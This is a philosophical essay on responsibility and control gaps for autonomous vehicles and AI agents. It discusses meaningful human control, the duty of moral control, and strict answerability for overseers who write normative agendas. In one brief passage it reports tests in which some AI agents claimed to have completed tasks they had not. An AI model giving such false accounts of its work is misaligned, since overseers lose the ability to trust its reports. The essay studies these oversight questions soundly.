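Because control gaps are dangerous, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that there is a duty to avoid or close them, the *duty of moral control*. It is a second-order duty because it concerns an agent's ability to fulfil other duties. For example, a driver has a first-order duty not to run people over and a second-order duty to stay sober enough to fulfil it. The idea comes from Robert Goodin, who held that people with an obligation should make sure they can meet it. Van den Hoven used a related idea of Goodin's in his 1998 work on information technology, twenty years before he and Santoni de Sio proposed their conditions for meaningful human control.

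People bear this duty for themselves, and enablers bear it for artificial agents. Designers, engineers and manufacturers are responsible for how a machine works, and regulators for whether and where anyone may use it. The two-level structure fits machines less well than it fits people. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write that an artificial agent with a control gap is prone to violate its own first-order obligations. But they also think only moral agents can bear responsibilities, and a car is not a moral agent. It seems better to put both duties on the enablers, who must not harm pedestrians with the car and must therefore make sure it can avoid them.

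Enablers can close a control gap by increasing an agent's control or by reducing the control it needs. There are two ways of doing each:

1. **Moral agency.** They can turn the artificial agent into a moral agent or, if it already is one, restore its moral control to the proper level. This is a more realistic option for companies than for cars.
2. **Meaningful human control.** They can enable operators to understand a partly autonomous machine and correct its decisions. In a company, they can align people's roles better, for instance so that information reaches the person who needs it.
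3. **Safety engineering.** They can add barriers that prevent accidents, such as software that limits how much money an employee can put at risk, or barriers that reduce the damage, such as a backup generator for a power cut.
4. **Social control.** They can change the conditions in which the agent operates, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas or requiring an online casino to have its security certified.

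Meaningful human control is now only one of several ways to make a machine acceptable. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, giving a car its own lane could help bring it under meaningful human control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would probably call this social control, since the car meets fewer pedestrians but responds to them no better. Their description seems more accurate. It also shows how far the standard has moved from guidance control, because a machine that poses almost no risk may need hardly any responsiveness to reasons. For example, a delivery robot in a sealed tunnel does not have to respond to pedestrians at all.

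Christian List would instead allow autonomous machines in high-stakes settings only if they, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that this may settle who is responsible but doesn't give the machine any more control. If a manufacturer appoints someone to answer for a car with poor brakes, for example, the car is still just as dangerous.

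### Blame for breaching the duty

So far we have described what is wrong with a machine without blaming anyone. Enablers are to blame when they breach their duty. If they leave a control gap open, they are in principle directly to blame for that, even if nobody gets hurt. If the gap then leads to an accident, they are also indirectly to blame for the accident. Suppose two companies release the same car with the same neglected defect, and only one of the cars hits somebody. The engineers at both companies are to blame for neglecting the defect, but only those whose car hit somebody are also to blame for an injury.

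A control gap can also excuse people lower down in an organisation. If bad management leaves employees short of supplies or under too much pressure, they may make mistakes they could not reasonably avoid. When the enablers are to blame and the operators are not, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks take this as a sign, though not proof, of a control gap in the organisation.

This helps in many of the cases that worried Copp and Pettit, who thought that a company might do wrong even if none of its members was to blame. But the problem of many hands can also arise among the enablers, as with the five small mistakes that delayed the car's brakes. If we look further up the chain for people who are indirectly to blame, we may find another group with small faults.

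Veluwenkamp and Hindriks nevertheless claim that if an artificial agent has a control gap, its enablers "must have failed" to fulfil their duty. Suppose the chips in a car's brakes pass every known test. After three years, a previously unobserved chemical reaction slows the chips, and the cars start hitting pedestrians three times as often as is acceptable. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, calls such cases "hard cases" because a machine causes harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. She writes about autonomous weapons, but the brakes raise the same problem. The cars clearly respond too slowly to pedestrians, yet it is hard to see what anybody failed to do.

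One way to defend the claim is to measure risk by the evidence available at the time. By that measure, the risk was acceptable, so the cars had no control gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's discussion of the sober driver suggests this view, since they infer that her risk was acceptable from the fact that she was not to blame. But then the control gap would have appeared when somebody discovered the reaction, even though the brakes were just as slow the day before. The concept would also be much less useful, because we want to be able to call a machine dangerous before we know whether anyone was negligent.

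Another defence is to take the duty literally. If enablers must *ensure* that there are no control gaps, then the makers of the brakes did fail, but their ignorance excuses them. The words "in principle" allow for such excuses. But the makers of any car could be sure of fulfilling such a strict duty only by never selling it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reject the "fatalist" view that the risks of artificial agents are bound to be too high, so they should not want a duty that only a fatalist could be sure of meeting.

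A control gap is a defect in an agent, and it is usually, but not always, somebody's fault. Enablers have to take reasonable care to find control gaps and must act quickly once they know of one. If carmakers take reasonable care but a chemical reaction they didn't know about makes the brakes fail, they are not to blame for the first injuries. They would be to blame for later ones if they learned of the reaction and kept selling the cars. This does not bring responsibility gaps back, because blame for the first injuries is not fitting. But closing control gaps and finding people to blame are different tasks, and evidence that a machine is unsafe does not yet show that anyone did wrong.

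### The people who get hurt

Making a car safer does little for someone it has already injured. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) argues that AI can also cause such a person a second, "hermeneutic" harm, which is a harm to their ability to understand what happened to them. We make sense of an injury partly by adjusting attitudes such as resentment as we learn more about whoever caused it. For example, we may stop resenting a driver when we learn that the sun blinded her, or resent her more when we learn that she was drunk. AI agents can disrupt this process, and the victim may then suffer hermeneutic harm whether or not there are responsibility gaps.

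This might happen to the parents of the child by the park. The car detected their child and behaved much as if it had decided what to do, but it had no motives and cannot regret anything. If the parents ask about the designers, they may learn that there were hundreds and that all of them were careful.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that fewer people will suffer this harm if enablers close control gaps. That is true, but some accidents will still happen within the acceptable level of risk, and their victims are the least likely to find anyone to blame. The comparison with young children may help more. People know how to stop resenting a three-year-old, and perhaps they will learn to do the same with machines. But they know what three-year-olds are like because they have been one and have often raised one, and they don't know a car's software in that way. So it seems that a company that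 has met the duty of moral control could still owe victims something, such as a clear account of what happened.

Whether the victims' resentment also counts against the view that nobody is to blame depends partly on how reactive attitudes relate to responsibility. Oimann and Tollon distinguish theories on which these attitudes make people responsible from theories on which they are at best a good guide to who is responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue as if they held a theory of the second kind. They ask whether anyone meets the conditions for blame, and if nobody does, they treat any remaining sense that someone must be to blame as a mistake. Defenders of the first kind can't dismiss people's attitudes so quickly, but they also have to ask whether the resentment is fitting, because otherwise a majority could make young children responsible just by blaming them. Oimann and Tollon found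 nobody who held a theory of the first kind and also believed that AI creates responsibility gaps. The argument about victims is stronger if it doesn't depend on this dispute, since confusion and distress are bad for people even if no resentment is fitting.

### Veluwenkamp's revision

In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) still considers the concept of a responsibility gap defective, but he no longer simply discards it. He proposes replacing it with two more precise concepts: an *epistemic responsibility gap*, which is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a *control misalignment*, which is a fault in how control is distributed.

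The first of these returns to a problem that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks set aside in their 2024 paper. They mentioned there that complicated algorithms and organisations make it hard to attribute blame, but said that responsibility gaps were supposed to be a deeper problem. The new concept is coherent, because somebody can be to blame without anyone being able to find out who. It also gives designers something to do that safety alone does not require, such as keeping records of who approved which change to a car's software. These records would help a court find the negligent camera engineer, but they would not help in the case of the careful designers, where nobody is to blame.

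"Misalignment" also seems to cover more than "gap" did. A control gap is a shortage of control, but control can also be held by the wrong people. In the convoy of trucks bound for Rotterdam, the leader had too much control and the drivers behind had too little, and making the trucks follow more reliably would have made this worse.

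## Whether a forward-looking reading of control is coherent

Control gaps and misalignments are faults that somebody ought to fix before anyone gets hurt. Guidance control was originally a condition for judging people after they had acted, but it is generally coherent to turn such a condition into an aim. For example, a court uses the rule that a will needs two witnesses to judge a document whose author has died, and a solicitor uses the same rule to draw one up. But the solicitor wants the will to be valid, whereas no designer wants anyone to be blameworthy. If the requirement on systems is forward-looking, it must be so in some other way.

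### Three things called "forward-looking"

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes retrospective responsibility, which is closely connected with praise, blame and desert, from questions about a person's duties, such as a parent's duty to care for a child. Philosophers have used "forward-looking" for such duties, but also for two other things:

- **An obligation to see to it that something is so.** Ibo van de Poel, following Robert Goodin, uses "forward-looking responsibility" in this sense.
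- **A justification of blame by its effects.** Blaming people may make them, or others, behave better.
- **A property demanded of a system before it acts.** A regulator might require a vehicle to stop for pedestrians before allowing it on the road.

Some philosophers have long justified blame by its effects. In 1930 Moritz Schlick argued that when we ask who is responsible for an act, we are asking whose motives punishment would have to influence to prevent a repetition. J. J. C. Smart argued that it makes sense to scold a schoolboy who was too lazy to do his homework, because he may try harder next time, but not one who couldn't understand it. The usual objection is that on such a theory we should blame innocent people whenever doing so has good effects.

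Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer have more careful versions of the forward-looking view, on which blame helps people become more responsive to moral reasons. Vargas uses this effect to justify the practice of blaming as a whole. Within the practice, people can still judge a person by what she did and how much she cared about others, so he doesn't have to recommend blaming the innocent.

To see that the three things are separate, suppose a city is planning driverless buses on a route past a primary school.

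The director of the bus company has an obligation to make sure the buses don't endanger the children, even if the city has set no standard for the vehicles. Suppose she neglects this and dies before anyone finds out. She still had the obligation, even though blaming her now would improve nobody's conduct.

A teenager on a bus pushes past an old man to get a seat. Telling the teenager off can be justified by its effect, which is to make him more considerate. He had a duty not to push, but he had no obligation to see to it that the passengers were safe, and nobody has demanded anything of the bus.

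Finally, suppose the city rules that no driverless bus may use the route unless it stops for children in the road. The company can comply by leaving its buses in the depot, so nobody yet has to ensure that any bus can stop for them. Nobody has done anything wrong either, so there is no blame to justify. The rule becomes a design requirement for the company only once it decides to run buses on the route.

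### What tracing is for

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracing "much more than" a way to find someone to blame. They are demanding that a system include people who can and will act to prevent harm. Obligations support this demand but are distinct from it. An operator can have a duty to check a system, as a pilot has a duty to check his cockpit, and be too lazy to do it. The system then still lacks somebody motivated to prevent harm.

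The paper does not justify blame by its effects. The tracing condition could be read that way, since people who understand that others may react to what they do have a reason to be careful. But the definition refers to *legitimate* reactions, and nothing in the paper suggests that the reactions are legitimate because they make people careful.

The 2021 paper is closer to that view. In a footnote, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn readers not to confuse active responsibility with a forward-looking account of culpability. But in the main text they defend blame partly because it expresses the moral sentiments of people who have been wronged and strengthens commitment to shared norms, and "possibly most importantly" because it reduces undesirable behaviour. They worry that culpability gaps would give designers less incentive to pursue safety. They also describe a fair distribution of culpability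 as the "direct goal" of tracing, whereas the 2018 paper emphasised prevention. One condition can serve both goals, but evidence that it helps prevent harm doesn't show that it distributes culpability fairly, or vice versa.

### The control that an obligation needs

In *Responsibility beyond Control*, Van de Poel and Sand (2023) ask how much control people need before we can reasonably give them an obligation to see to it that something is so. They start from Goodin's account, in which such an obligation requires people, at a minimum, to satisfy themselves that some process will bring about the result, check from time to time that it is still working, and change or replace it if it no longer seems likely to succeed.

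Their example is the director of a public transport company, who has to see to it that passengers travel safely. She should hire qualified drivers, buy safe vehicles and have them inspected. If she does none of this and the passengers happen to arrive unharmed, she hasn't fulfilled her obligation. If she does all of it, she has fulfilled it even if a storm or a terrorist attack injures them.

She therefore needs only to know of at least one feasible process that leads to safe journeys, and to be able to monitor it and intervene so that it succeeds under normal circumstances. She doesn't need regulative control, which would be the power to guarantee safety whatever happens. Van de Poel and Sand argue that this is a form of guidance control, in which her supervisory acts must come from her own reasons-responsive mechanism and the outcome must respond to those acts.

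They explain the second part as requiring that she can bring the outcome about in at least *some* possible circumstances. That seems too weak, much as braking in a single scenario was too weak a standard for a car. A director who could keep the children safe only if the street were empty isn't in a position to take on the job. The reference to normal circumstances sets a better standard.

Guidance control makes sense as a forward-looking condition on the person who has the obligation. But a design requirement often obliges people to create control that nobody has yet. If an obligation presupposes control, it is puzzling how anyone could be obliged to create that control.

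Van de Poel and Sand respond to this problem by distinguishing the responsibilities that others can attribute to us from those we take on ourselves. A resident who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood has no power to lower the speed limit, so it would be unreasonable for others to make her responsible for safe streets. But she can reasonably take on that responsibility if she has good reason to think she can acquire enough control, perhaps by organising her neighbours or getting elected to the city council. If she does, she also has an obligation to increase her control.

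Taking on such a responsibility is usually praiseworthy but optional. They suggest it can become obligatory when the problem is serious or urgent, or when someone is unusually able to deal with it or already connected with it. A company that wants to run driverless buses past a school fits this description fairly well, since it would be creating the danger and knows the buses better than the parents do. It also has an easier option than the resident, because it already controls whether the buses run and can leave them in the depot until it has enough control over what they do on the road.

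### The category charge

Even if people can have an obligation to create control, there may be something wrong with the kind of control they have to create. The category charge and the circularity charge are reconstructions of worries about this, and do not come from a particular critic. The category charge is the simpler of the two:

1. Guidance control is a condition for moral responsibility.
2. Only a moral agent can be morally responsible.
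3. A system made up of buses, software, engineers and traffic rules is not a moral agent.
4. So it makes no sense to require guidance control of such a system.

As it stands, (4) doesn't follow, because something can meet one condition for responsibility without being capable of responsibility. But the worry has some basis in the 2018 text. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that fails the tracing condition to a brainwashed person, whose behaviour responds to somebody's reasons but not to "the agent's reasons". We know whose reasons should have governed the person's act, whereas a bus never had reasons of its own that a manipulator could replace.

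The best reply is that persons bear the duty and the system is only its object. In "A sees to it that X", A has to be an agent, but X can be a fact about anything. An engineer may have a duty to see to it that a bridge carries its load, but this doesn't give the bridge a duty to carry it. The same reply works when the director is herself part of the system, since the captain of a football team can be obliged to see to it that the whole team, including herself, arrives on time.

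This reply succeeds, but it means that the system doesn't literally have guidance control. A bus can respond to a child in the road, in the sense that it would behave differently if she weren't there, but it can't accept that it is a fair target of resentment, as Fischer and Ravizza's ownership requirement demands. So the system has a counterpart of reasons-responsiveness, but only people can have anything resembling ownership.

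### The circularity charge

People often describe meaningful human control as whatever keeps humans morally responsible for what a system does. If we also decide whether people are blameworthy by asking whether they kept the system under such control, we seem to be going round in a circle. In fact, a crude version is worse than circular. Let *M* mean that a system was under meaningful human control, and *B* that somebody is blameworthy for a harm it caused:

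1. *M* if and only if *B*.
2. *B* if and only if not *M*.
3. So *M* if and only if not *M*.

Defenders of the requirement can easily remove the contradiction by saying that people remain *open* to blame, meaning that they would deserve it if they did something wrong. They need not claim that somebody is always blameworthy when a compliant system causes harm. Line (1) is then about being open to blame and line (2) is about deserving it, so (3) no longer follows.

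This doesn't yet give the requirement any content. If we can find out whether people are open to blame only by asking whether the system is under meaningful human control, and vice versa, the requirement doesn't help an engineer decide which sensor to buy. We need a standard that we can apply without first knowing whom to blame.

Most of the 2018 account passes this test. The reasons a system must track come from elsewhere, such as traffic rules or the laws of war, and we can test whether a bus stops for children without deciding who would be at fault if it didn't. We can also check whether the director understands what her buses can do. The weak point is the clause requiring somebody to be in a position to understand that others may have *legitimate* moral reactions towards them. If we define a legitimate reaction as one towards somebody whose system meets, or fails, the tracing condition,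 the condition becomes circular. The solution is to use the ordinary conditions for deserved blame to determine which reactions are legitimate.

One of those conditions is that the person did something wrong, and what counts as wrong also needs to be specified. An obvious suggestion is that taking less than reasonable care is wrong. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse when no one is culpable, and that society accepts this if people took all reasonable precautions. They would accept machines on similar terms, as long as the tolerance for failure is as low as is technologically feasible and the risk to each person involved is as small as possible.

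Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that appealing to reasonable standards of care is "close to question-begging", because it is still unclear whether we can set such standards for AI as we do for bridges. Learning systems can be hard to predict, and designers and managers rarely have exclusive control over them. This is a good reason not to rely on the phrase "reasonable care" alone, but a standard can be unsettled without being circular. The city could require a bus travelling at 30 kilometres an hour to stop for a child who steps out 20 metres ahead, even in the rain. It could also require the director to read the test reports every month and withdraw any bus that fails. People might object that 20 metres is too lenient or that monthly checks cost too much, but they could settle these objections by looking at injuries and costs, without deciding who deserves blame.

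### The changed-subject charge

The answer to the circularity charge makes another objection more pressing. The figure of 20 metres comes from what it takes to protect children, whereas guidance control was supposed to make blame fair:

1. Guidance control matters because it is unfair to blame people for what they did without it.
2. The threshold for the requirement on systems depends on how much protection people need from harm.
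3. The need for protection can change without any change in what makes it fair to blame somebody.
4. So the requirement on systems doesn't measure what makes blame fair.

The premises seem true. If the city moves a bus route from an industrial estate to the road outside the school, the buses have to respond more reliably to children. The director will have more to do, but she is no better at recognising reasons and acting on them than before.

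*Moral Responsibility Must Look Back* (2024) makes the related argument that theorists who would remove every backward-looking ground from the practice of holding people responsible are removing moral responsibility, not revising it. In the most typical cases, we hold people responsible partly because we believe they deserve punishment or reward simply for what they did. If this is right, a theory that relied only on the effects of blame would no longer be about moral responsibility, and neither would a theory on which people deserved blame just because their system exposed others to too much risk. But the argument requires responsibility to be only *partly* backward-looking, so it doesn't rule out forward-looking obligations alongside desert.

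A defender of the requirement should accept the conclusion of the changed-subject charge and deny that it is a problem. Guidance control is the control condition for blameworthiness. The requirement on systems helps with a different condition, because it tells us what counts as *wrong*. If the director has to read the test reports every month and doesn't, she does something wrong. Whether she deserves blame for it still depends on the other conditions, including guidance control over her own conduct. (If we prefer Vincent's test, which looks at how somebody responds to reasons over time, we should apply it to the director's record and not to the bus's.)

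This reply succeeds only if we distinguish the two kinds of control. We can't infer that the director lacked guidance control because a bus fails to respond to children. She may have chosen cheap sensors after careful deliberation, in which case the bus's failure is a result of her control. We also can't infer that the people behind a bus were in a position to deserve blame because the bus responds well. The changed-subject charge is a good objection to anyone who makes either inference, and the shared word "control" makes both tempting.

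### From obligation to blame

If the wrong is a failure to meet the requirement, we still need to know how failing to meet an obligation leads to blame. Van de Poel describes two ways people become answerable, or in his terms "accountable", for a harm. When a child is hurt, the bus director is answerable if she had an obligation to see to it that no child was hurt and didn't carry it out properly. A vandal who sprays paint over the cameras of a bus never had that obligation, but he broke a duty not to damage the bus, and he is answerable if the damage led to the injury.

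In both cases, the person must have the capacities of a responsible agent, have done something wrong, and have some causal connection with the harm. An answerable person is also blameworthy unless they have an excuse such as ignorance or compulsion.

The causal connection can be much weaker for the director than for the vandal. Van de Poel thinks we don't have to show that her failure caused the harm, because she was obliged to prevent it. Suppose she skipped the brake inspections, and a bus hit a child because of a software fault that no brake inspection could have revealed. It seems right that she has to explain herself, since the children's safety was her job. But even if she has no excuse for skipping the inspections, it would go too far to blame her for the injury as well as for neglecting the brakes.

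In *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, the legal philosopher Antony Duff states the general principle that the responsibilities people have before an event (prospective) help determine the ones they have after it (retrospective). We hold a mother responsible for her son's truancy only insofar as it was up to her to make sure he went to school.

The principle gives a necessary condition for holding her responsible but leaves open what would be sufficient. Under English law, a court may convict a parent even if she told her child to go to school and punished him for staying away. Duff asks whether the law should be so strict. On Goodin's account of seeing to it that something is so, the answer would depend partly on what she did when telling him stopped working. She has fulfilled her obligation if she tried everything she reasonably could, but not if she could have arranged for somebody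 to walk him to school and never tried.

Duff includes the responsibilities people have as citizens and as human beings, so the principle covers the vandal as well as the director. Retrospective responsibility can also create new prospective responsibilities, as when a court convicts somebody and she has to pay a fine. The duty to pay the fine is different from the duty she broke, so this does not create another circle. As long as the original duty has content of its own, we can work out what somebody owed before asking whether she deserves blame.

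Baum and colleagues apply the principle to AI agents. Suppose the research-group leader's agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. They would ask whether her instructions protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she checked and revised them often enough for the risks involved. They would not ask whether she foresaw or controlled that particular message, because she delegated so that she would not have to look at every message. If she was negligent in setting or reviewing the instructions, she is open to blame in the ordinary way.

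They also make a stronger claim, that to specify, monitor and refine the conditions under which the agent acts is to fulfil her obligation. On their view, we don't need a separate theory to connect oversight with responsibility. This is plausible if oversight includes deciding whether to use the agent at all, as it does for them. If nobody can oversee a system properly, they say, the obligation is to wait. But their claim doesn't settle what counts as adequate oversight, and people are likely to judge this with hindsight, when the instruction that would have stopped the manuscript from going to the wrong person looks obvious.

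Van de Poel and Sand distinguish the two kinds of responsibility by the point in time from which we ascribe them, which need not be the present. We can ask what obligations somebody had last year, but we should answer as if the outcome had not yet occurred. So we should judge the group leader's instructions by what she could have known when she wrote them.

Designers can also coherently use a condition for judging past acts as a guide to the future, by applying it to an imagined accident. Before the first bus runs, they can suppose that it has hit a child and ask who would be to blame, and whether that person would have had a fair chance to prevent it. They may find that everyone would have a good excuse because nobody had read the test reports. They can then make sure that somebody reads them, without hoping that anyone will ever be blameworthy.

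### Two reasons to accept the requirement

Somebody who believes in desert can accept the requirement because it specifies part of what people owe those they put at risk. If the director lets an unsafe bus run, she wrongs the children outside the school and may deserve blame. Believers in desert also have a reason to care about what people in the system know and how they are trained, since it is unjust to blame somebody who had no fair chance to do better. They should reject only the idea that we can tell who deserves blame just by checking whether the system meets the requirement.

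A theorist who justifies blame by its effects can accept the same requirement as a way to make blame more effective. If people know in advance what others will expect of them, the prospect of blame can improve their conduct before anyone gets hurt. Blaming an operator who had no idea what the bus could do achieves little, so these theorists also want the people in charge to have the relevant knowledge. McGeer emphasises that when we blame people, we treat them as capable of responding to moral reasons and can help them to do so. Engineers who expect to explain themselves to parents may look at the test results from the parents' point of view.

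Someone who thinks nobody ever deserves blame could still support the requirement for the children's sake, but not on the grounds that it keeps people morally responsible.

People who agree on the requirement can still disagree about what to do when someone breaches it. If the director dies before anyone discovers her neglect, a believer in desert will say that she was blameworthy, whereas Schlick and Smart would see little point in asking whether she was unless the answer could influence other people. Vargas could also call her blameworthy, because he justifies the practice of blame as a whole and doesn't have to show that each judgement within it does some good.

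The disagreement can also affect how people run a system. In aviation, some reporting schemes let pilots report their own mistakes in confidence, because pilots who fear punishment are more likely to hide them. Suppose the bus company finds that blame makes its engineers hide faults too. A theorist who cares about the effects of blame then has a direct reason not to blame engineers who come forward. A believer in desert can support the same policy, but has to accept that the company will sometimes withhold blame from engineers who deserve it.

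## Answering for harm without being to blame

Even if nobody blames an engineer for a fault she has reported, she still has to explain how it happened. Similarly, when an autonomous system causes harm and nobody deserves blame, somebody may still be *answerable* for it and owe others an explanation. Baum and colleagues argue that proper oversight of an AI agent guarantees that someone is answerable for any harm that falls within the overseer's role. They build on *AI and Responsibility*, an earlier work by one of them, Maximilian Kiener.

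### Answerability without fault

Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) divides holding people responsible into two stages. Suppose a neighbour drives into your parked car. You would expect him to explain himself, and you could criticise him if he walked off without explaining. At this stage he is answerable, but you don't yet know whether he is to blame. He might have swerved to avoid a small boy, which would justify the damage, or the steering might have failed on a car he maintains well, which would excuse it. You could reasonably blame him if he had swerved to avoid a snail, because that would neither justify nor excuse the damage.

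Moral answerability is therefore typically *strict*, meaning it doesn't depend on fault. Strict liability goes further, because a court would convict even a defendant who proved she took all reasonable precautions. Under Britain's Food Safety Act 1990, a shopkeeper who sells unsafe food has to answer for it in court, but she escapes conviction if she proves she took them.

Kiener proposes that a person is morally answerable for a harm if two things are true:

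1. The person caused the harm or contributed to causing it.
2. The person had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

He illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Drivers are obliged to guard against collisions, so the driver meets both conditions. The child's parents can demand that he acknowledge his part in the death, explain what precautions he took and assure them that he meant no disrespect. His answer can be short, perhaps only that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. He owes them this answer even if they already know he took care.

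Kiener's argument for this starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that when we don't do what we have reason to do, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A father who had good reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The lorry driver took every reasonable precaution but still didn't achieve their purpose, which was to keep anyone from being hurt. Kiener thinks answering to the parents is part of the next best thing, because a driver who dismissed the death as bad luck would add disrespect to their loss. He presents this as the best explanation of what the driver ought to do, not as a proof.

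The example convincingly shows that the driver would be callous to walk away. That alone doesn't clearly show that he in particular owes an answer, since a witness who shrugged at the death would be callous too. But the driver can explain what he was trying to do, which a witness could not, and the parents have a claim on him that they don't have on a passer-by.

### Setting the agenda in advance

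Baum and colleagues apply strict answerability to AI agents that carry out long series of actions without asking permission for each. The agent that handles the research-group leader's correspondence also arranges her meetings and deals with dozens of items an hour, so she can't approve each one. If she only looked at summaries afterwards, she might notice a harmful pattern too late. They therefore want her to exercise much of her control beforehand, by writing a *normative agenda* that sets out the conditions under which the agent acts. An agenda typically contains:

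- the purposes the agent should pursue, and which of them takes priority when they conflict
- limits on the actions, data and contacts open to it
- values and commitments it should weigh when no rule settles a case
- triggers for handing a decision back to her, such as high stakes or an unfamiliar situation

She can't foresee everything, so the agenda is always provisional. From time to time she reads the agent's records, looks for patterns she would reject, and revises the agenda. While reading, she may also notice commitments of her own that she had never thought to write down.

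Three premises support the claim that this kind of oversight simply *is* the fulfilment of her obligation to prevent harm:

1. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation, attached to a role, to guard against the harms that one's activities may cause other people.
2. Oversight through an agenda is also grounded in a role, because the agenda sets out the reasons that the role gives the overseer.
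3. When the activity is using an AI agent, writing and maintaining the agenda is what guarding against those harms consists in.

The first two premises show only that the obligation and the agenda have a common source. A teacher's role requires both teaching and marking, but these are different tasks. So the claim depends on the third premise, that the overseer has nothing further to do. Baum and colleagues qualify this premise by saying that her oversight must be more than a formality and that she may have other duties in other roles.

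Even with these qualifications, the third premise seems too strong. The group leader could tell her students that an AI agent handles her mail, and that they should knock on her door if it turns them away. This would protect them well, and she would be doing it as their supervisor, but it would not change how the agent acts. Counting this as part of the agenda would make the premise true only by letting "agenda" mean whatever she ought to do about the agent. More plausibly, writing and revising the agenda is a large part of fulfilling her obligation. This weaker claim is enough for the case for answerability, which requires only that she has the obligation.

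### The students who couldn't get a meeting

The agent declines meetings for sensible reasons, either because the slot is taken or because the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, while journalists and collaborators book well ahead. Suppose in one month the agent refuses 15 of 20 requests from students and only 4 of 20 from everyone else. No single refusal looks wrong, but together they have cut a student off from supervision, and he has missed a thesis deadline.

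He has a right to an answer from the group leader even if she can't reconstruct how the agent weighed his requests, because he is asking about her conduct as well as the agent's.

She might *justify* the refusals. If the group had to finish a grant application that month, and the students' salaries depended on it, she could say that the agenda ranked their requests correctly and that nothing went wrong. Or she might offer an *excuse*, admitting that the agenda should have treated supervision differently from routine requests but explaining why it would be unfair to blame her. Perhaps the department had abolished the students' fixed weekly meetings without telling her, so she had no reason to expect them to depend on the agent. If she has neither, she is open to blame, as she would be if the records had shown the pattern after a week and she hadn't bothered to read them.

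Baum and colleagues distinguish three main cases of harm:

| Case | Example | Who must answer | Who is open to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable agenda | An exchange of a kind nobody had seen before exposes a confidential draft | The group leader | Nobody |
| Negligent oversight | The agenda ignores supervision, or she never reads the records | The group leader | The group leader, unless she has an excuse |
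| Failure of the technology | The agent disregards a clear instruction to put students first | The provider, and possibly the group leader too | The provider, if it was at fault |

The technology can fail in two ways. The software may be unable to represent the agenda properly, for example because it turns a commitment that should be weighed against others into a rigid rule. Or it may represent the agenda correctly but not follow it. Baum and colleagues cite tests of working agents in which some reported that they had completed a task when they hadn't. They think current systems probably don't meet their framework's demands, so the obligation to wait would already apply to high-risk agents.

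The group leader oversaw the agent well in one of the first two cases and badly in the other, but she has to answer for the harm in both because of her role and her part in causing it. Baum and colleagues accept this, since they say strict answerability applies whether or not she went through the formal steps of oversight. So whether someone is answerable does not depend on meaningful human control. Even an agent that ignored every instruction would have users and makers who had to answer for it. Good oversight makes a good answer possible, because the group leader will know what she asked for, what the agent did and what she changed, and the student can check her answer.

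### Shoemaker's objection

The philosopher David Shoemaker would deny that anyone has to answer for the harm when the agenda was reasonable. On his view, people are answerable for a harm only if it reflects their judgement, so that it makes sense for them to look back and change how they make decisions. The lorry driver has nothing to change, and neither does a group leader whose agenda was flawless. Shoemaker also argues that answering for one's conduct requires access to the reasons against it, which means both the ability to respond to those reasons and an opportunity to do so in the situation. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, there was no such opportunity.

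Kiener agrees that answerability requires both ability and opportunity, but he distinguishes two senses of "opportunity". A *situational* opportunity is a chance to respond to a reason at the moment of action, which the lorry driver didn't have. A *prior* opportunity is a chance to take precautions against a type of harm. The driver had this kind, since he could check his brakes and keep to a safe speed, and the risk of hitting somebody gave him a reason to do so. The group leader has the same sort of opportunity each time she writes or revises the agenda, even if no revision would have revealed the danger to the draft.

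This reply meets the objection about opportunity, but Shoemaker could still say that the driver *took* his opportunity, so he has to answer at most for his precautions, not for the death. To rebut this, Kiener needs Gardner's idea that the reasons behind the precautions still apply after the precautions fail. Anyone who rejects that idea will probably think the driver owes the parents kindness and the facts but isn't answerable for their child's death.

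Whether anyone is answerable also depends a lot on how broadly we describe the type of harm. The engineers of the care home robot that hurt Tom could not have guarded against the specific combination of his unusual way of speaking and a lawnmower. They could have guarded against injuries to residents whom the robot lifts, and this description seems right because anyone who builds such a robot has reason to consider that danger. But some harms are of a type that nobody has had reason to consider. People then have no prior opportunity to prevent them and no obligation to guard against them, so nobody is answerable under Kiener's condition. An agent that can act in open-ended ways is more likely than a lorry to cause such a harm.

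### A duty of office?

People can owe an explanation without being morally responsible for anything. If a newspaper asks about the student who missed his deadline, the university's press officer may have to explain what happened as part of her job. Strict answerability would be much less interesting if it were only this kind of duty.

It is more than that for two reasons. The press officer did nothing to cause the harm, so she doesn't meet Kiener's condition. Her explanation would also be different, because she can report that a grant application had priority on the agenda, whereas the group leader has to say why she thought that was right and whether she still does. Similarly, if a company hires a director to take public responsibility for its cars and she had no part in a crash, she owes the victims an explanation only because of her office.

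It is harder to say whether this amounts to *moral responsibility*. Shoemaker thinks that our practices contain three distinct conceptions of responsibility, while Angela Smith's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012) defends a unified account against him. Kiener borrows Smith's definition of an answerable person as someone whom others can intelligibly ask for the reasons behind her conduct. But Smith, like Shoemaker, ties answerability to the person's own judgement. Kiener drops that requirement, so he can't rely on earlier accounts of answerability to show that his version is a form of responsibility. Duff's view supports Kiener better, since Duff thinks that people are responsible when some person or body holds them responsible within a social practice. But offices are also part of social practices, so Duff's account makes the boundary between answerability and duties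 of office less sharp.

Strict answerability seems to be a thin kind of moral responsibility. It still requires control, because people who couldn't respond to reasons when they took their precautions had no prior opportunity in Kiener's sense. This requirement is close to guidance control over the precautions, though not over the harm. But strict answerability doesn't imply that anyone deserves anything bad. Baum and colleagues claim only that it closes the responsibility gap "on its accountability dimension". Of the four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish, it helps with the moral accountability gap but not the culpability gap.

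### A victim who wants blame

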